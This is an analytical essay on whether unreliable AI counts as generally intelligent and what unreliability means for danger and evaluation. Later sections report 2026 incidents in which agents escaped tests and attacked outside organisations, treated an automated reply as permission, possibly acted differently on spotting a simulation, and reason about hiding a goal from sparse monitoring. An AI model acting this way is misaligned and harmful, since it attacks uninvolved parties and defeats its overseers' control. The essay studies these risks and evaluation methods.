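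Mitchell recommends the methods of researchers who study babies and animals, who design control experiments to rule out simpler explanations for a success. Li and colleagues did much the same when they paired each car-wash question with one that had the opposite answer. Her argument weakens the inference from a high score to a general ability, but doesn't show that the ability is missing. It also has little force against results that nobody could have memorised, such as the Jacobian counterexample.

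*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) gives a recent example of a flawed benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which raises their scores.

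Landgrebe and Smith go much further than Mitchell and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They illustrate the difficulty of learning from averages with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average result is a gain of 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9. They hold that human behaviour is too changeable for any model of past data to capture. But even if no program can reproduce a human mind, a generally intelligent system only has to do comparable work, perhaps by other means. People also learn from the past in a changing world and usually cope.

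In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can give a system skill by supplying enough training data. This objection would apply even to a perfect test. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and experience. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) has a similar worry about the resources behind AI systems, and compares calling them intelligent to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and calling it flight.

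Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play chess equally well, but if the rules changed, the fast learner would probably master the new game first, and this is the ability Chollet has in mind. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against his view, but it depended heavily on the harness and doesn't show how much training on similar problems the model needed beforehand.

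### Definitions that require a level or a profile

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind, rates the depth and breadth of a system's abilities separately. To count as "competent" AGI, a system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it can still fail at the rest. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the framework rated the systems of the time as "competent" only in the narrow category.

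*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, requiring an AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human cognitive abilities into broad categories using a century of test results. The tests cover ten areas worth 10% each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Newer models may do much better, but uneven abilities would still keep them below 100%.

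A total below 100% doesn't show whether a system is slightly weak everywhere or hopeless at one thing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore varies how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The general formula for an average of this kind is

score = [(1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ]^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the score in area i, n is the number of areas, and a lower p penalizes weaknesses more. Take a system that scores 100% in nine areas and 10% in the tenth. With p at 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 91%. As p approaches 0 the result falls to 79%, and at −1 it is 53%. If the tenth score were zero, the overall score would also be zero for any p of 0 or below.

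The argument for penalizing weaknesses comes from human psychology, where an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs a person's life. But an impaired person can still be intelligent. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models' forgetfulness to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the standard from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't specify whether a system may rely on prompting, which matters for a system that works only when a person gives it a task.

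People who use these different definitions can agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so that current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose asking how generally and reliably models perform instead of whether they are intelligent. They point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones.

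To tell such systems apart, Dhar and colleagues measure how widely success is spread over levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

generality = 1/S

Here ψ(h) is the average performance at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by that performance. Scattered successes give a large S and low generality. But the formula can also give a weaker system a higher score. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 scores only 0.43. An evaluator would therefore have to report capability alongside generality.

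### Whether AI abilities share a general factor

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

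His main analysis covers 19 models and five benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. He computed the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variation, and the combination captured 4.50 of the five units, or 90%.

Part of this reflects progress over time, because later models are better at almost everything. Removing that trend lowered the factor's share to 77%. The share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialized. But each period included only seven models, and his statistical tests did not confirm a second factor.

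Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative. He takes this as a sign that models lose some of one ability as they gain another, but removing the factor would produce much of this pattern even without such a trade-off. The factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five remainders that vary by similar amounts and sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports.

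A strong general factor also doesn't mean that any model is equally good at everything. If three models score 85, 90 and 95 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in vision, their scores are perfectly correlated, but all three are much better at mathematics than at vision. The factor also doesn't have to be a single mental capacity. Krakauer points out that developers train models on overlapping data and try to improve their scores on known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together. His results are good evidence that models which lead on one common text benchmark usually lead on others, but not that those models will count mugs correctly.

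### When a failure counts against competence

A system can have an ability and fail to show it. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over words when tired hasn't forgotten the language. (Competence in this sense is narrower than capability, which depends on results.)

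In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction, because a test may handicap one side in a way unrelated to the ability being tested. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have applied the idea to language models. They warn against overlooking obstacles that keep a competent model from succeeding, and against dismissing a model's method merely because it differs from the one people use.

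Researchers can identify an obstacle by removing it without giving away the answer. With image-processing programs, Claude Fable 5 solved 40 more of Zhang and colleagues' 85 picture puzzles, so its earlier failures on those 40 don't count against its competence. It still failed 42 puzzles, and those failures do count against it unless someone finds another obstacle.

The answer also depends on which ability is being judged. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models that helped with impossible plans usually had the relevant knowledge. But their failures are good evidence that they are weak at detecting when that knowledge matters, which is also part of reasoning.

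This kind of defence needs a limit, because someone who can always blame an unnamed obstacle never has to accept that a model lacks an ability. An explanation deserves more credit if it predicts which change will fix the failure before anyone tries it, and if that change also fixes similar failures.

Successes need the same scrutiny. The network that relied on rulers classified skin lesions well without being very good at recognising cancer. A single success is also stronger evidence of ability on some tasks than on others. A model that chooses to drive to the car wash once in ten attempts may have been lucky, since there were only two options, but luck is very unlikely to explain a correct counterexample to a conjecture that had stood for 87 years.

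### How far the comparison with people holds

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about errors by arguing that people are unreliable too, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Anyone who says that errors disqualify AI therefore has to explain why people are different. The comparison also applies to manipulation, because people fall for frauds, and to dependence, because scientists need colleagues and everyone needs farmers. There is also evidence that people are unreliable on tasks used to test AI. Human raters averaged 90.8% on Humanity's First Exam, below the leading models, and more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's poll would have walked to the car wash.

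Having the same error rate as a person is a weak reason to trust an AI system as much, because copies of a model can all make the same mistake. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a form, about ten will misread it. If a model reads 99% of forms correctly but always misreads one kind, 1,000 copies of it will all misread a form of that kind.

Shared errors don't show a lack of intelligence, since a thousand human clones with the same blind spot would still be intelligent. But they do raise the question of what Chen and colleagues are comparing with a person. A contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?", and sees no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two users' conversations with the same model. If "it" refers to the model as a whole, a thousand identical mistakes are really one mistake, and comparing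 the model with one clerk understates the consequences of that mistake.

Unexpected failures weaken the parity argument more, because they make it harder to infer intelligence from behaviour. AI systems are jagged, so a few good answers are weaker evidence of their other abilities than the same answers from a person would be. Chen and colleagues say that we already have more evidence of intelligence from models than we demand of individual people. That may be true, but we also need more from models, including separate tests of abilities that an examiner would take for granted in a person.

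People can often warn others about where their own mistakes are likely. One commenter on Daily Nous suggests that a philosophy professor could roughly describe the limits of their knowledge, and that their mistakes would probably fit that description. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested gave no useful warning of their failures on customer-service tasks, but this difference between people and agents could shrink as calibration improves.

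AI systems are also worse at learning from correction. An employee who hears that a refund was wrong will usually remember it the following week. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a correction lasts only for that conversation unless the software around the model saves a note and the model later applies it. Developers can retrain the model and correct every copy at once, which no company can do with its staff, but they may fix only the example they know about.

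How much this matters depends on the definition of intelligence. Chollet considers slow learning a shortfall in intelligence itself, which no amount of existing skill makes up for. Chen and colleagues' view allows a system to be generally intelligent even if someone has to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

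## What unreliability means for danger

A system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent or reliable. It can fail at most attempts and still do harm if one succeeds. A burglar who tries every door in a street needs only one to be unlocked, so the residents are safe only if all of them are locked.

If a harmful attempt is easy to repeat and only has to succeed once, the danger depends on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Safety depends on something like pass^k, the chance that all k attempts go well, when a single failure would cause the harm.

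### What retries do to a success rate

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Few companies would keep an employee who finished three jobs in ten, but an attacker with that success rate and five independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

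1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be between 29% and 99%.

The opposite calculation applies to an agent that does harm when it fails. Suppose an agent causes serious damage in only 1 run out of 10,000. Over a million runs, the average number of damaging failures is

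1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

For a 99% chance of getting through a million runs without any, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

The 83% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If an attack always works on 30% of networks and never on the rest, repeating it on the same network is pointless, although an attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can try another. The average of 100 failures holds whether or not the failures are independent, but independent failures would arrive a few at a time, while failures with a shared cause, such as a faulty update, could all happen at once.

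Repeated attempts are closer to independent on some kinds of task than on others. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that collects recent benchmark results, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of tax tasks on a single attempt and on about 29% in all five attempts. Independent attempts would give the same figure, since 0.78⁵ is 29%. On customer-support tasks for a bank, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% on one attempt and 21% in all four attempts, whereas independent attempts would give only 2%. Its banking failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, so retrying would help less than on the tax tasks.

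Retries can also be costly, because a failed attack may alert someone. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c is the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good, then

chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures never get the attacker shut out, a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually. If half of all failures get the attacker shut out, the chance of eventual success falls to 46%, and if every failure does, it falls to 30%. Good detection can therefore remove most of the benefit of retrying, even if the attacker is just as capable as before. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the chance of being shut out after a failure was effectively zero.

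### Cyber ranges since April

Success rates on the ranges rose quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. It also completed a second range, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. But both ranges represented small, undefended networks on which the attacker already had a foothold.

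AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, the Institute announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

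A model that succeeds twelve times in a row may still fail sometimes, but one with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak only about 5% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. When a model succeeds almost every time, pass@k and pass^k are nearly the same, and its unreliability offers no protection.

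The test has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to the network than intended. The range ran automated protection software, but no security team responded to the attack. Fifteen hours would give a team a long time to notice an attack, and defenders can stop even a model that almost never fails if they catch it before it finishes. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

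### Competence and restraint in the incidents of 2026

The ranges measure what models can do when told to attack, but several incidents in 2026 involved attacks that nobody had asked for. An agent can cause trouble through incompetence, when it can't do what it is trying to do, or through a lack of restraint, when it does something unauthorised. Better skills should reduce harm of the first kind but can increase harm of the second.

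In July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The agents were good enough at hacking to get out of the test and into another company's systems, but they lacked restraint, and the containment around the test failed. METR investigated the break-in and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That many would almost certainly not have joined if each agent had only a small, independent chance of overstepping.

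Later in July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own tests, after an error left a test environment connected to the internet. The models were again competent, but their restraint is harder to judge. If they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, much of the fault lay with the setup.

AISI had a similar problem. It gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the classifiers, which are programs that detect and block attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison notes that most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions.

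The agents in these runs failed mainly in restraint, although their instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't cover how the agents could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. Willison found the behaviour unsurprising in agents with internet access and no classifiers. That explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they attacked strangers, so the runs are still evidence of weak restraint. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI responded by building internet access controls and monitoring that can block agents in real time.

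Simulations let researchers count such behaviour without endangering anyone. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the test, and AISI had again switched off the classifiers.

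These rates combine restraint with competence:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If a score counts only completed attacks, a model that attempted an attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those attempts would score 6%, while a model that attempted one in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeded would score about 29%. The second model would look worse even though it attempted attacks half as often. Greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Sol and Astra, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often. To separate a model's skill from its tendency to attack, an evaluator would have to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

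Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of the results, although it thinks similar behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

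OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in those tests, and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may stay within its scope in one situation and exceed it in another.

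OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found. A model that stays within its scope most of the time can be good enough for a demonstration but unacceptable for a product that runs millions of times.

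### Slow adoption as a safeguard

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that unreliability limits harm by slowing adoption. Organisations don't give a system important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones, so a system without common sense should fail early, while little is at stake. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything more important.

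The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well, since it failed a test and its developer held it back. Companies' limited use of agents fits too. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that 68% of the agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

But an early test protects people only if it resembles later use. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a program from the medical-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests, partly because it considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Because of these misleading tests, it was used in hospitals, where it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

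Slow adoption also can't prevent harm that happens during development. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a developer's test.

Attackers don't wait for AI to be widely adopted either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they base their view of misuse on a different argument. They expect the outcome to depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. For years, free programs have found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition won't be smooth.

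Defenders may not have long to prepare. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved after its September release, an open model could solve it between January and April 2027. Users can remove an open model's safeguards. It is reasonable to expect hospitals and banks to adopt automation slowly, but that offers little protection against people who want to do harm.

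### Accidents as the main danger

If AI systems are unreliable, accidents may be a bigger danger than plots. *The Hot Mess of AI* lends some support to this view, because it found that models' errors became less systematic over long tasks. The total harm from accidents also depends on how much people use a system:

expected harm = number of runs × failure rate × average harm per failure

If an improved model fails a tenth as often and companies respond by using it for 20 times as many tasks, the number of accidents doubles even though each run is safer. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed medium- or high-severity rule violations on 6% and 12% of tasks, respectively. A company that gave an agent 1,000 similar tasks a day could expect dozens of such violations.

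Narayanan and Kapoor expect a country that regulates AI poorly to suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, which gives its government a reason to be careful. They accept that a careless company's accidents may harm others instead. The July break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test, and an agent with internet access could do the same to a company in another country.

The break-in also shows how the word "accident" can mislead. It was an accident in the sense that OpenAI didn't intend it, but the agents weren't bad at hacking, and more competent ones might have done more damage. The view that accidents are the main danger fits the year's record only if accidents include skilled behaviour that nobody wanted. Improving a model's general competence would help prevent clumsy deletions and wrong refunds, but not another break-in like the one in July.

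### Hidden goals and long plans

Some people fear that an AI system could secretly pursue its own goal for months or years. *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that systems that can't do ordinary office work reliably could not carry out the thousands or millions of precise steps needed to take over the world. As with any long task, the chance of failure grows with the number of steps.

The argument is weaker for plans that allow repair. An attacker who fails to enter a network can usually try something else, at least if nobody notices. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools. They succeeded in every completed run, even though the runs typically lasted 15 to 43 hours. Poor results on tax or banking tasks didn't predict this success.

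The argument is stronger for concealment, because a system can't make people forget what they have seen, so it has to avoid detection every time. Suppose an agent with a hidden goal has a 1% chance of giving itself away on each occasion, and someone would always notice. Its chance of staying hidden for 300 occasions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

That advantage disappears if nobody is watching. The agent would have a more than 99.8% chance of staying hidden for the same 300 occasions if automated checks missed the slips and a person examined only one record in 2,000, which is the rate at which people see the flagged records on Anthropic's main platform.

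Unreliability is therefore a reason to think a long secret plan is less likely to succeed, if monitoring is good and people act on what they find. It is a poor reason to dismiss shorter plans, and the argument weakens as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which they can't do with a human conspirator.

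### Dangerous abilities that arrive first

Morris and colleagues describe a different concern, the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in one area but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They also give the opposing argument that a system with very uneven abilities may be less likely to escape human control, because it can't carry out plans that need many different skills without relying on people to fill the gaps.

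Unreliability can make an AI system less dangerous or more dangerous, depending on which abilities are missing. A system that can hack is less dangerous if it can't plan. If it can do both, it is more dangerous when it can't tell what it is authorised to do.

The jaggedness index can be the same for two systems that pose very different dangers. Suppose one system has z-scores of 2 in hacking, 2 in planning and −1 in judging its authority, while another scores 2 in hacking, −1 in planning and 2 in judging its authority. Both have an index of 1.41, but the first is much more worrying because it plans well and misjudges its authority. The full profile of abilities matters more for safety than any single measure of unevenness.

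A model with more even abilities isn't necessarily safer either. Morris and colleagues point out that a serious attack combines reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge, so improvement in a model's weakest abilities may be a sign that it will soon be able to carry out complex plans. They want evaluators to track which abilities are improving fastest, so that vulnerable sectors such as power and banking have time to prepare.

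The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra partly supports this position. The model was skilled enough to complete attacks, but its judgement about authorisation was poor. However, it had recognised the relevant fact, because it noted in its reasoning that a reply was probably automated and then went ahead anyway. Training a model to recognise boundaries won't be enough if it can recognise one and still cross it. Morris and colleagues call for research into how jaggedness relates to real harm.

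### What evaluators should report

A danger claim holds that a system could do a particular kind of harm under some realistic conditions, while a safety claim holds that harm will be acceptably rare under all the conditions in which people will use the system. Evaluators need different tests for the two claims.

| | For a danger claim | For a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| System to test | The strongest version an attacker could obtain, with a good harness and a large budget | The product that people will use, with its actual safeguards and permissions |
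| Main result | Chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the cost of each attempt | Number of failures, number of runs and an upper limit on the failure rate |
| Conditions to state | Which safeguards and defenders were absent, and how much help the system had | Which situations the test covered, including hidden instructions and unclear authority |
| Harm to describe | What one success would give an attacker | How bad the worst failure was, and whether failures happened together |
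| Main reason for doubt | The system may have had too few attempts or too little computing | The system may have recognised the test, or the test may have missed a situation |

One verified success shows that an attack is possible, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the model might have succeeded with more attempts or a larger computing budget. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable agents appear. Its cyber time horizons use an 80% success rate, which is useful for tracking progress but stricter than an attacker needs. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, so a horizon set at a 10% success rate would be more informative about danger.

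No single run can settle a safety claim. If an evaluator sees no failures in n independent runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, in a mix of situations that matches real use. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 million would take about 300 million. Few evaluators could test a long task that many times, so safety must rest partly on limits that hold when the model fails, such as restricted permissions and a network with no route to the internet. Evaluators should test these limits separately and report the results.

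A safety report should also distinguish misuse from unauthorised action by the model, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* does. A model that refuses a criminal's request may still take actions that an honest user has not authorised.

The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show why a model's hacking ability and its tendency to overstep its authorisation need separate tests. Sol never solved Zero Energy, so an evaluator who used that cyber range to judge safety would have preferred it to Astra, even though Sol overstepped its authorised target in 48% of OpenAI's tests. Astra overstepped in none of those tests, but that doesn't make it safe, because it could take over a well-protected network when someone disabled its safeguards and told it to.
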